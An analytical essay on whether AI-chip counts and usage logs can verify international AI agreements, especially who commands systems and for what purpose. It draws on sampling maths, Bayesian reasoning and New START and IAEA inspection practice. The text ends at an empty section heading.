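# Verifying control by auditing hardware and usage logs

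## Four things an inspector might want to know

Arms-control verification means judging whether a state is keeping an agreement that limits its weapons. Much of it involves counting missiles in silos, tanks in depots, or kilograms of plutonium in a store. Researchers have proposed that agreements on artificial intelligence could be verified in a similar way, with inspectors counting the specialised chips on which large AI systems run and checking logs of what those chips computed. But a government that fears a rival's weapons or AI systems usually also wants to know who can order their use and what they are for, and it is not clear that a count or a log can show this.

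### How states check a promise

Monitoring means collecting observations about what a party has or does. Verification means using those observations and other evidence to judge whether the party is keeping an agreed rule. The inspected party is the one whose compliance is in question, and the inspecting party is the one checking it. In a treaty between rivals, each state is usually both.

*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), a US Congressional Research Service background paper, treats monitoring as one of five components of verification. The treaty text defines compliance, and monitoring systems gather data. Analysts then sort and compare the data, political leaders decide whether the results amount to a violation, and governments respond if they do. The paper describes the leaders' decision as "essentially a political, rather than technical, process", because treaty language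 has gaps and some data stay ambiguous however long analysts work on them.

The United States and Russia collect most of their information about each other from outside each other's territory. Treaties call a state's own instruments for this "national technical means of verification". The phrase covers photographic satellites, radar stations and electronic surveillance, which a state would run anyway for intelligence. It has never had a precise definition. Krass (1985), in a study for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, gives American negotiators' usual explanation, which is that the Soviet Union would not explicitly recognise US intelligence activities in third countries as legitimate, and the United States would not accept a definition without that recognition. On-site inspection takes place inside the other state's territory, under treaty rules, and includes visiting teams,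 staffed posts outside selected facilities, and sensors. One reason to send inspectors is that a satellite can count missile launchers but cannot show how many warheads each missile carries.

Most inspection starts from a declaration, the inspected party's own statement of what it holds and does. A declaration is correct if every entry in it is true, and complete if nothing relevant is missing. Completeness is much harder to check, because the inspector has to search places where the party has declared nothing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. In 1993, after undeclared material and activities were found in some states under its comprehensive inspections, it began a programme to test declarations for completeness as well as correctness. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons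 for AI Treaties* that the agency looks for secret sites by combining its own analysis with voluntary tips from national intelligence services.

Decades later, inspectors still sometimes verify one property without the other. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 states. For another 61 that had also accepted its stronger inspection rules, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared.

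### What there is to inspect in AI

An AI chip is a processor that does very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Training is the long computation that produces an AI model from data. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or label a photograph. Engineers measure both in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Compute means both this work and the hardware that does it.

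*Verification of Frontier AI*, a UN Scientific Advisory Board paper by independent scientists, describes compute as one of the most promising things to inspect, largely because it is physical. A hall full of chips takes up space and draws power, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. One company, TSMC, manufactures roughly 90 percent of the most advanced chips, so a verification system would need the cooperation of relatively few firms.

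In an example that later sections also use, a company owns and runs a data center that holds 10,000 AI chips. It uses 7,000 of them for a commercial chatbot, and its country's defence ministry rents the other 3,000 to analyse satellite photographs. The country has signed an agreement with a rival that requires each side to declare its large AI data centers and keep every training run below 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The agreement has no rule about who commands the systems, but the rival very much wants to know. The rival's inspectors might want to establish four claims.

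| Claim | What it would say about this data center |
|---|---|
| Inventory: how much hardware exists, and where | 10,000 chips stand in this building, and there are no undeclared ones here or elsewhere |
| Activity: what the hardware did | 7,000 chips ran the chatbot, 3,000 analysed photographs, and nobody trained a model above the cap |
| Command: who could order or forbid that | Named officers decide what the ministry's 3,000 chips do, and can stop it |
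| Purpose: what it was for | The ministry looks for ships in distress and does not pick targets |

**Inventory** is closest to traditional arms control. Satellite images help find a large data center, and inspectors on site can match serial numbers against the declaration. The agreement may also need a counting rule, which is a convention for converting objects into the number the treaty limits. Chips differ in speed, so a treaty might count an older chip as half a newer one.

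An inspector can also use an accurate chip count to estimate the most computing a site could have done. Suppose, for round numbers, that each chip can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The whole site can then do 10<sup>19</sup> a second, and a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would occupy all of it for 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 116 days. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and at 40 percent of full speed the run would take about 290 days. An inspector who is sure of the count and sure that the site opened two months ago can therefore rule out a breach of the cap at this site without reading any logs.

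An inspector can't tell from the count which of the many computations below that ceiling took place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, describes "a large leap" from locating a data center to determining its use. Its methods cover the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months, so the example is well within their scope.

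**Activity** is recorded in usage logs, which list what ran on a machine, when, and under which account. One line might show that 3,000 chips ran an image-recognition model from 02:00 to 05:30 on 14 March, under an account called imaging-02. Since the inspected party runs the machines, it may be able to edit the log. One safeguard is attestation, in which a device cryptographically signs a statement about its own state or activity. In one design that Baker and colleagues discuss, a chip starts up only with approved system software. That software keeps traces of each job and signs them with a secret key that the inspected party cannot read or overwrite without leaving evidence. An inspector can then check that a trace came from that chip and that nobody has altered it since.

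The signature covers only what the device can observe. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives the example of a tamper-detecting power meter, which could attest to its own readings and integrity but not to the computation that used the power. Logs can also fail in the same two ways as declarations. Every line in the data center's log could be true while 500 chips never appear in it. To rule that out, designers rely on compute accounting, which means checking that the declared uses account for all the work the chips could have done.

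**Command** is a claim about people. Command authority is the recognised and effective power to order or forbid a use. A colonel's power is recognised but not effective if written instructions require her approval for every job on the ministry's chips, but the software starts jobs whether she approves or not. A system administrator with the master password has effective but unrecognised power if he can start or stop anything in the building but no regulation gives him the right. The log line for imaging-02 is consistent with a job ordered by the colonel, one started by the administrator, or one started by a program using the account without either of them being involved. An approval record, meaning evidence that a named person or office authorised a particular action, would narrow this down. So would proof of a human in the loop, meaning that an action cannot proceed without a human decision.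 Inspectors would need to obtain this evidence separately, because neither kind can be inferred from the fact that 3,000 chips ran a certain model that night.

Ownership does not settle who controls the chips either. The company owns all 10,000, but the ministry directs 3,000 of them by contract, and an emergency law might let it take the rest. Baker and colleagues concentrate on rules about models, data and code. They do not claim to cover the ownership structures of AI companies, although they think some of their methods, such as whistleblower programmes, could help there. They also ask whether the cloud provider or its customer is responsible when inspectors find a violation, and whether the government backed it. They suggest a duty to report, under which a provider that ought to have noticed a violation and kept quiet would look complicit. That might work well as a rule for assigning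 responsibility, but it is a presumption added to the technical findings, which would not identify who gave the order.

**Purpose**, or intended use, is what someone holds or runs the hardware for. The ministry declares that it searches photographs for ships in distress. The same model on the same chips would find the same ships for a navy that wanted to sink them, and the two searches could run identical operations. The only differences might be in where the results went and how people used them.

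Activity records can still provide some evidence of purpose, particularly if inspectors may examine the data as well as the amount of computing work. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could restrict large models for military use by limiting the weapons data that go into them, though they note that small models may often be enough for narrow military tasks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board goes further, saying it could be possible to verify whether an AI system is in use in a particular sector, such as healthcare, finance or the military. That looks optimistic, because the hardware mechanisms in its brief attest to properties of a computation, while whether a use is military depends on who the customer is and what they plan to do.

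Nuclear inspectors partly avoid the same difficulty. For states under its comprehensive agreements, the IAEA defines diversion as removing nuclear material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown", so an inspector who finds material missing does not also have to prove what it was taken for.

### Two senses of "under control"

Saying that a country's AI is under control can mean that the country stays within agreed limits or that authorised humans decide what the systems do. People easily confuse these meanings, perhaps because both sound safe, but in the example either can be true without the other.

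Suppose all 10,000 declared chips are where they should be, the log is true and complete, and no training run comes near the cap. Meanwhile, the ministry has connected its photograph-analysis model to a coastal missile battery, which automatically fires at whatever the model marks as hostile. The inspectors would correctly find that the country has kept every rule in its agreement, even though authorised humans do not decide what its weapons do.

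Suppose instead that the defence minister secretly orders 4,000 more chips for the basement and a training run of twice the permitted size. Named officials approve each step and could stop the run at any moment. Humans are in full command, but the country is plainly breaching its agreement. A disciplined chain of command might even make the breach easier to hide.

The two senses overlap when one of an agreement's limits is that humans must make the decisions. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that this understanding appears in no written statement from their talks. Such a promise concerns who is in command, whereas most technical proposals for AI verification begin with chips and what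 they compute, because inspectors can examine those.

The question is whether evidence about what hardware exists and how it is used can certify claims about who commands it and for what purpose. If a log shows the ministry's chips idle for a month, an inspector learns something about what the ministry did not do with them, but certifying a claim takes more than informative evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service, past US governments considered a treaty effectively verifiable if the United States was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. That test does not require certainty, and the IAEA openly says that it cannot give absolute assurance either.

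Command is particularly hard to verify because it can change quickly. Moving 4,000 chips into a basement takes trucks, electricians and probably some weeks, so inspectors have a chance to notice. But the ministry could take the officer out of the decision to fire by changing one setting in its software, and inspectors would still count 10,000 chips the next morning.

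## Theory: what a count or a log can establish

An inspector can check whether a data center's declaration is honest by opening a random sample of its cabinets. Suppose the 10,000 chips stand in 1,000 cabinets of ten, and 20 of the cabinets do not match their entries, perhaps because someone has swapped in faster chips. If the inspector opens 100 cabinets at random, she will find two of the mismatched cabinets on average, and will probably find at least one.

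### What a random sample finds

Write N for the number of declared items, d for the number that are irregular, and n for the number the inspector checks. C(N, n) stands for the number of different ways of choosing n items from N. Of these possible samples, C(N − d, n) contain no irregular item at all. If every sample is equally likely, the chance of finding at least one irregular item is

P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

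For N = 1,000, d = 20 and n = 100, this probability is about 0.88, and checking 200 cabinets would raise it to 0.99. The size of the site matters little. If the same 2 percent of cabinets were irregular in a data center with 10,000, 100 checks would still find at least one irregular cabinet with probability 0.87. The same arithmetic applies to the lines of a log, provided the inspector has a way to check each line.

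Most verification regimes rely on some form of random sampling, according to *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which applies the method to satellites that might carry warheads. The IAEA sets its sample sizes with an approximation to the formula above. Krieger and Burr compare this approximation with the exact version in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*.

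The method gets much weaker as the number of irregular items falls:

| Irregular items among 1,000 | Chance that 100 random checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 50 | more than 0.99 |

These figures assume that the inspected party cannot influence the draw. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, designed a way to guarantee this for digital records. The party holding the records first sends several independent servers a list of hashes, one for each record. A hash is a short code that changes if the record changes. A few seconds later, a public source of random numbers that neither side controls emits a value that determines which records the party must reveal. The party could still cheat by registering several slightly different versions of the list and showing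 the auditor only the draw that favors it most. With ten bad records in 1,000, five hidden attempts would raise the chance of escaping detection from 0.35 to 0.88. The auditor can prevent this by fixing a name for the audit in advance, because an honest server accepts only one list under each name.

The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every irregular item she sees. If she recognises only half of them, the 0.88 falls to about 0.64. At nuclear sites, measurement error makes recognition difficult, because removing a little uranium from each of many containers may leave every reading within the instrument's normal range. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, therefore assume that the diverter will choose whichever mixture of large and small thefts is hardest to detect. Their worked example uses invented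 but realistic numbers for an enrichment plant with 1,800 cylinders of uranium, on which inspectors make 137 measurements. The diverter's best plan is to take almost everything from one cylinder of enriched uranium and the rest of a "significant quantity", roughly what one bomb requires, from the depleted stock. The inspectors would detect this with a probability of only 11.2 percent, because they measure 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders and so usually miss the nearly empty one.

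Sampling items from a declaration tests whether the listed items are correct, but it cannot reveal items that the inspected party left off the list. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that their own protocol has this limit.

The main difficulty in checking claims about command is recognising a violation. Nothing inside a cabinet shows who controls its jobs, so an inspector has no chance of recognising a cabinet under the wrong person's control, however many are sampled.

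### Two ministries with the same log

Suppose the count is perfect and the log is complete and unaltered. Two defence ministries each rent 3,000 identical chips, and each log shows 400 imaging jobs in March, all with a colonel's signed approval. In one ministry, the colonel reads each request and would refuse a bad one. In the other, the colonel's superiors have told her never to delay a job, so she signs whatever the software proposes. Nobody made a bad request in March, so the two logs are identical.

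Bayes' rule gives the confidence an inspector should have after seeing such a log. Call the two possibilities D, that the officer decides, and F, that her approval is a formality. If R is the record, then

P(D given R) = P(R given D) × P(D) / [P(R given D) × P(D) + P(R given F) × P(F)]

Suppose the inspector starts with a probability of 0.7 that the officer decides. In either ministry, the probability of a clean log is 0.95, and lost entries and clerical errors account for the other 0.05. By Bayes' rule, her probability after seeing a clean log is (0.95 × 0.7) / (0.95 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.7, so she has learned nothing about who decides. Another month of the same log would not help, and neither would better cryptography, which would make a clean log more credible in both ministries equally.

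Inspectors could learn more by slipping a request that breaks the ministry's own rules into the queue on an unannounced day. Suppose an officer who really decides refuses it with probability 0.95. Suppose also that where approval is a formality, the record still shows a refusal with probability 0.6, because a software filter or an alert clerk may catch the request first. If the inspectors see a refusal, the probability that the officer really decides rises from 0.7 to (0.95 × 0.7) / (0.95 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3), or about 0.79.

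That is a modest gain for an intrusive test. If the bad request went through, the probability would drop to about 0.23, so the test is better at exposing an empty formality than at confirming a real decision. Five refusals in a row would raise the probability to about 0.96 if the tests were independent, but a ministry that had seen the first two would probably learn to recognize planted requests.

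How well a record distinguishes between the two possibilities depends on the ratio of its probabilities under each. A useful record is therefore one that a ministry whose approval is merely formal would have trouble producing. Locking the colonel out for an hour and seeing whether the chips fall idle is a good test of whether the software needs her signature, but it would not distinguish these two ministries, because the chips would fall idle in both. The delay between request and signature might distinguish them if one colonel took four minutes and the other took eight seconds. But once the second ministry knew that inspectors looked at delays, it could program the software to wait.

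The starting probability also matters. A more suspicious government that began at 0.2 would move only to about 0.28 after the same refusal, and the two governments would still disagree though neither had made a mistake. In practice the disagreement may be worse, since Krass's study for SIPRI warned that states, like individuals, tend to use evidence to reinforce their existing attitudes.

### Why an honest state might refuse the better test

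Planting requests in a ministry's queue means letting a rival into its chain of command. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why a state might refuse such access even when it has nothing to hide. In their model one state may secretly arm while another watches. In each period, arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. When it does not succeed, the watching state notices the attempt with probability τ. The first state will keep to an agreement if

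δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the value the agreement saves by preventing an arms race or a war, and also the most the watching state could offer as a reward. G is how much better off the arming state would be with the new weapons than if its rival had caught and punished it. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward at stake multiplied by the chance that cheating is discovered. It includes λ because in the model the watching state learns of arming when it succeeds. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost.

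In a made-up example with S = 10, k = 1, λ = 0.1 and no discounting, the condition requires monitoring to catch an attempt with a probability of at least 0.89 in each period if new weapons would be worth 100 to the cheat. If they would be worth 50, a probability of 0.33 is enough. Coe and Vaynman prove that when inspections reveal no military secrets, some agreement is always possible and its monitoring never has to be perfect.

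Inspections usually give away some sensitive information. If the inspecting state would learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the agreement, the other state would be foolish to admit inspectors. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to satisfy the inspecting state without leaving the inspected state too vulnerable, and sometimes no level of access does both.

Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspectors needed access to both while the United States was helping his domestic opponents. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing visits, and senior American officials took this as a sign of guilt. In terms of Bayes' rule, they judged obstruction much more likely from a guilty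 Iraq than from an innocent one. If Coe and Vaynman are right, a ruler afraid of a coup would have obstructed the inspectors in either case, so the obstruction should hardly have changed the officials' minds.

The model leaves out false alarms and degrees of arming, both of which matter for logs. It also fits command badly. One software setting can remove an officer from a decision, so there is no long attempt to catch, and unlike a new weapon, the change may never become visible. To prove that the officer is still part of the decision, a state would also have to show who can give orders, by what channel and how quickly they answer. An enemy planning a surprise attack would want that information, so governments would probably guard it more closely than a count of chips.

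The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, identify two relevant properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which affects how many unrelated secrets an inspector might see. Missile silos are easy to recognise and stand apart from most other activity. Nuclear material is hard to classify because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But relatively few facilities handle it, and states have accepted intrusive inspections there.

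In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) repeats Vaynman and Volpe's example of a technology that does badly on both properties. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, in a factory full of legitimate trade secrets, which is one reason the treaty banning biological weapons still has no standing inspection system. Daley places large AI clusters somewhere between the silo and the fermenter, because they are easy to spot but one cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. That placement seems fair for establishing how large a training run was, but AI chips look much more like the fermenter when the question is who commands a job or what it is for, as with the ministry's search for ships.

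### Who decides how much is enough

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered to both sides because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. No seismologist had calculated that three inspections were too few or that seven were enough. Daley describes both figures as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

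The sampling formula has the same gap. It gives the number of checks only after somebody has decided how many irregular cabinets matter and what chance of missing them is tolerable. Among 1,000 cabinets, an inspector must open about 140 to have a 0.95 chance of finding at least one irregular cabinet if 20 are irregular, and 950 to have the same chance if only one is.

Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, argues that states agree on verification when the important players, at home and abroad, want the treaty and believe that workable checks will not cost too much. Opponents make the checks harder to design in order to block the treaty. Her history runs up to the Reagan administration's announcement that a complete test ban was not a priority even if the United States could verify it satisfactorily, which suggests that verification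 had never been the main objection for some American opponents. In a later book, *The politics of verification*, she follows the argument into the Clinton years and finds that the end of the Cold War did not settle how much verification is appropriate.

Technical evidence still matters. An instrument's detection limit doesn't depend on politics, and an opponent of a treaty may be pointing to a real loophole. For instance, a state could in principle evade a nuclear test ban by muffling an explosion in a large underground cavity. Daley notes that the method was real but that its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban could assume that the cheating would go smoothly, while supporters could stress how difficult it would be.

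Daley argues that in AI these difficulties make one another worse. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents on the other side then use that doubt to demand a higher standard, which requires more intrusive access and increases the fear of espionage. AI speeds this up, because software good at spotting a forbidden training run in chip records is also good at inferring a laboratory's schedule or a country's reserve capacity from them. The inspected state must also consider what a rival might extract in five years from data it hands over today.

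This mechanism is plausible, but Daley does not measure its strength, and governments have overcome a similar problem at least once. In the early 1980s the United States proposed anytime, anywhere inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections at their own plants. Later in the decade they proposed continuous access to a single Soviet factory, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the gate without revealing the design of permitted ones. They knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations under this arrangement. The two governments agreed to a treaty by accepting less assurance in exchange for more safety.

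Daley wants AI monitoring to have the same quality as that sensor, which he calls filterability. The inspected state can check exactly what the inspectors collected and kept, and the answer about compliance comes separately from everything else. He thinks the idea that this can work against a determined state is still conjecture. Verifying claims about command would be harder still, because the sensor measured a physical feature of the missile, and nobody has identified a comparable feature that shows whether a colonel is exercising judgment.

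### Whether a low cap makes intention unimportant

An agreement could address the problem of the two ministries by keeping hardware so scarce that it hardly matters which ministry the inspector is looking at. Let p be the probability that someone misuses the permitted hardware and M the worst harm they could do with it. The expected harm is then at most p × M. Evidence about who commands the hardware lowers p, but a cap on hardware lowers M, and if M is small enough, the inspectors don't need to know p.

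Supporters of this reply can add that inspections do not have to catch every violation. The IAEA's stated aim, as quoted by Bevill and colleagues, includes deterring diversion "by the risk of early detection". At the enrichment plant, a monthly detection chance of 11.2 percent would add up to about 76 percent over a year if inspectors drew a fresh sample every month while the uranium was still missing. A government that would lose trade or security if caught might well decide not to try. Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that with sufficient monitoring it does not matter whether the other side has aggressive aims, because the victim will see any violation and respond at once.

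The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s support the reply. Governments that distrusted one another limited their largest warships without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open where spies and journalists could see it. An admiral's private intentions mattered less as long as rival governments could count his ships and had time to build more of their own.

A cap on very large training runs has some of the same advantages. If the operator of the example data center hid 100 chips from the count, those chips alone would need almost 32 years at full speed to reach the cap, while all 10,000 would need 116 days. The inspector can tolerate missing them, and she can conclude without knowing who controls them that they will not produce a forbidden model of that size any time soon.

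The reply fails when a small quantity is enough to do the harm. A finished model generally needs far less hardware to run than it took to train. Suppose the software that chooses targets for the coastal missile battery runs on one cabinet of ten chips. A random check of 100 cabinets would include that one with probability 0.10, and if it did, the inspector would find ten declared chips where they should be. A cap low enough to stop the battery would have to forbid clusters of ten chips, which would also stop the chatbot and the search for ships in distress. Biological weapons pose a more extreme form of this problem, and the treaty against them prohibits agents by purpose instead of setting a cap.

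Lowering a cap also makes it harder to verify. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden weapon changes the balance of power much less when the other side already has 100. But a country with 100 permitted weapons can destroy many cities, so who can order their use matters a great deal. Under a limit of zero, that question almost disappears if the country really has no weapons, but one hidden weapon becomes very dangerous. No limit makes both problems small unless the weapon does serious harm only in large numbers, as battleships did.

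In AI, a given cap can also permit more harm over time. If better methods let developers reach the same result with a quarter of the computing, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would achieve what used to take 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Baker notes that an ideal threshold would be updated as methods improve. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain new abilities from extra computing when they answer questions, with no new training run to declare. A count of training operations would not reflect that improvement.

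Deterrence applies to fewer cases than the reply suggests. It works on governments that know the rules, are considering breaking them and would suffer if they were caught. Baker reports no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems. That may be partly because states expected the systems to work, although there were at most a few known attempts at serious violations to test them. By contrast, the ministry's system administrator could use the master password to start a job that no officer wanted. If the job runs on declared chips and stays below the cap, he breaks no rule of the agreement, and the inspectors have no violation to detect.

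## Treaty practice: counting missiles and nuclear material

States have used two counting systems for years, both concerned with nuclear weapons. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited long-range missiles, bombers and the warheads on them from 2011 until February 2026. The IAEA's inspection system, known as safeguards, tracks uranium and plutonium through civilian plants in most of the world.

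### What New START counted

New START, formally the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, set three limits and gave each country seven years to meet them. Each could deploy at most 700 intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers in total, carrying at most 1,550 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. The third limit capped launchers and bombers at 800, whether deployed or not, so that neither country could keep hundreds of empty silos in reserve.

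For missiles, New START counted reentry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads on their way back through the atmosphere. The 1991 START treaty had assumed that every missile carried the most warheads possible for its type, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains. The new rule gave a more accurate count, but inspectors had to look inside the missile's nose to check it.

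For bombers, however, New START made the count less accurate. It counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, whatever the bomber could carry. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) pointed out that a base with 22 nuclear B-52 bombers would count as 22 warheads even if it held hundreds of bombs and cruise missiles. Under the earlier Moscow Treaty, the United States had counted weapons stored at bomber bases and had moved large numbers of them to central storage. Under New START, where the weapons were stored no longer affected the count. American officials said they had wanted to count actual bomber weapons, but that Russia refused in order to avoid on-site inspections.

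The treaty's total therefore depended partly on its counting rules. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported expert estimates that each country had about 1,700 warheads deployed on strategic systems, out of roughly 4,000 altogether. An estimate above the treaty's limit of 1,550 would not by itself have meant a violation, because outside experts do not have to follow the treaty in counting all of a bomber's weapons as one warhead.

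Each country declared its forces in a shared database and reported changes to the other through a permanent communications centre. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier, which its owner applied and was not allowed to change. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the factory, so that the US could watch by satellite. If an inspector read an identifier at one base and the database listed that missile at another, the inspector would have found an error without seeing the rest of the force. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the negotiations, told senators that the ability to uncover such discrepancies would deter cheating, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*.

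Each side could make 18 inspections a year, down from 28 under the 1991 treaty. Ten were "Type One" visits to bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight were "Type Two" visits to places such as storage sites. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, argued that nothing was lost, because one Type One visit could check what had previously taken two, and because Russia had only 35 sites to inspect, compared with 70 across four countries under the earlier treaty. It quoted Admiral Mullen as saying that there were almost twice as many inspections per facility as before. That is true only if each Type One visit counts as two. Counting each visit once, the annual rate rose from 0.40 to 0.51 per site.

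### An inspection at a missile silo

In August 2011, ten Russian inspectors arrived at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to check its missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START Comes to Minot*. The base had received 24 hours' notice. The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* sets out the procedure for such visits, including how many minutes an inspector may look at a missile. For a missile in a silo, the procedure is roughly as follows.

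1. The team flies to an agreed point of entry and names the base it wants to see within four hours. Within another hour, the host must stop moving missiles, and vehicles big enough to hide one, out of the base. It may not open closed silos or start adding or removing warheads.
2. At the base, the team picks one silo. The freeze then ends for all the others. At the chosen silo, inspectors use a satellite receiver to check that its coordinates match the declared ones.
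3. From a spot normally within 50 metres, they watch the silo door open and keep the rim in view. The host must show them that any vehicle leaving the area is not carrying reentry vehicles.
4. The host may detach the missile's front section, which holds the reentry vehicles, and drive it to a closed room. Inspectors first check that the vehicle and the room are empty. A few of them look into the silo, for three minutes each, to confirm that the whole front section has gone.
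5. Inspectors guard or seal the exits while the host's technicians, out of their sight, remove the outer shroud and put covers over the reentry vehicles. If the covers are rigid, inspectors can measure them beforehand.
6. Each inspector may look at the covered front section for up to 15 minutes, from no more than five metres away. She counts the cones and compares the result with the number declared for that missile.
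7. The inspectors check that no reentry vehicle has been left elsewhere in the room.

Afterwards the two team leaders sign a report. Briefing slides from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee describe these reports as factual accounts of what happened on site.

Sometimes the front section holds objects that the host says are not nuclear. It may offer to prove this with a neutron detector, which its own staff operate while the inspectors watch. If the average background reading is B counts, the annex sets the comparison number at

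B + 4√B

With a background of 100 counts, the comparison number is 140, and an object that averages 140 or less passes as non-nuclear. A non-nuclear object would very rarely exceed 140 by chance, because random variation in such a count is about the square root of the background, or 10 counts here. If the average is higher than 140, the inspectors only record that it was.

These rules come close to the filterability that Daley wants for AI monitoring. The inspectors learn how many cones there are, but the covers hide the warheads' design, and the detector only counts neutrons and doesn't produce a picture. The procedure also covers only one missile. If 20 of a country's 300 missiles carried extra warheads, ten random checks in a year would have about a 50% chance of finding at least one of them, according to the sampling formula in the previous section.

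### What nobody asked the missile inspectors

No article of New START deals with who may order a launch. If Russia had secretly given a regional commander the power to fire his base's missiles without asking Moscow, every entry in the treaty's database would have stayed correct. American inspectors could have counted his warheads accurately, and the treaty would have given them no reason to ask about his orders.

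The treaty's inspection rules use the word "purposes" once, in a provision that let inspectors visit sites that had formerly held missiles or bombers to confirm that they were not being used for purposes inconsistent with the treaty. In practice, inspectors looked for missiles, launchers and bombers. A general's plans for an empty site would not have violated the treaty until an item limited by the treaty appeared there.

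When a limit depended on a weapon's purpose, the negotiators tied that purpose to something visible. A bomber equipped for nuclear weapons had to look different from one of the same type that was not, and the two kinds could not normally share a base. Neither side could put missile-defence interceptors in silos built for intercontinental missiles. This works as long as the physical difference convinces the other side. In 2018 Russia complained that it could not confirm that the bombers and submarine launch tubes the United States had converted and stopped counting were unable to use nuclear weapons. The dispute was about whether the United States could reverse the conversions, so proof that it did not currently intend to would not have settled it.

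The treaty came closest to addressing intentions when it required countries to prevent misunderstandings. If a country thought its actions might look ambiguous, it had to take steps to reassure the other, which could include giving advance notice that it was raising the readiness of its forces. Each country judged for itself whether its actions might look ambiguous, so the notice was useful mainly when a government wanted to be understood.

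### After the inspections stopped

The two governments halted inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), he said Russia could not allow Americans to inspect its nuclear sites, given the policy of Washington and its NATO allies. Russia also stopped supplying the data the treaty required, although both countries said they were still respecting its limits.

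Putin said he objected to the inspectors, and he kept the limits. That fits Coe and Vaynman's account, in which a state may accept a cap but refuse the access needed to check it. However, a government planning to exceed the cap would have good reason to give the same explanation. Each country could still count the other's silos by satellite, but by early 2026 neither had checked the number of warheads on the other's missiles for more than five years.

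The treaty had a term of ten years and allowed one extension of up to five, which the two governments had already used, so it ended on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the central limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump called this a "good idea" at first, but according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026), his government never formally replied. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did.

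That conditional promise is most of what has replaced the treaty. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiating team, warned senators that Russia could load extra warheads onto its missiles faster than the United States could if Washington ignored the offer and expanded its own deployed force. The inspectors at the silo used to be the main check on such loading.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits (Arms Control Today, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). The next day Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said he saw no grounds for saying that formal arms control talks would begin (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026). A week later Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said the three countries had not yet planned separate consultations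 on nuclear risks (Bashinform, *Ушаков*, 2026).

Some older arrangements survive, such as the one under which the United States and Russia warn each other before certain missile launches. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests that China might one day join them in a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, since it is unlikely to reach that number anyway. Such a limit would therefore be easy for China to accept but would restrain it very little.

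### Balancing the books on plutonium

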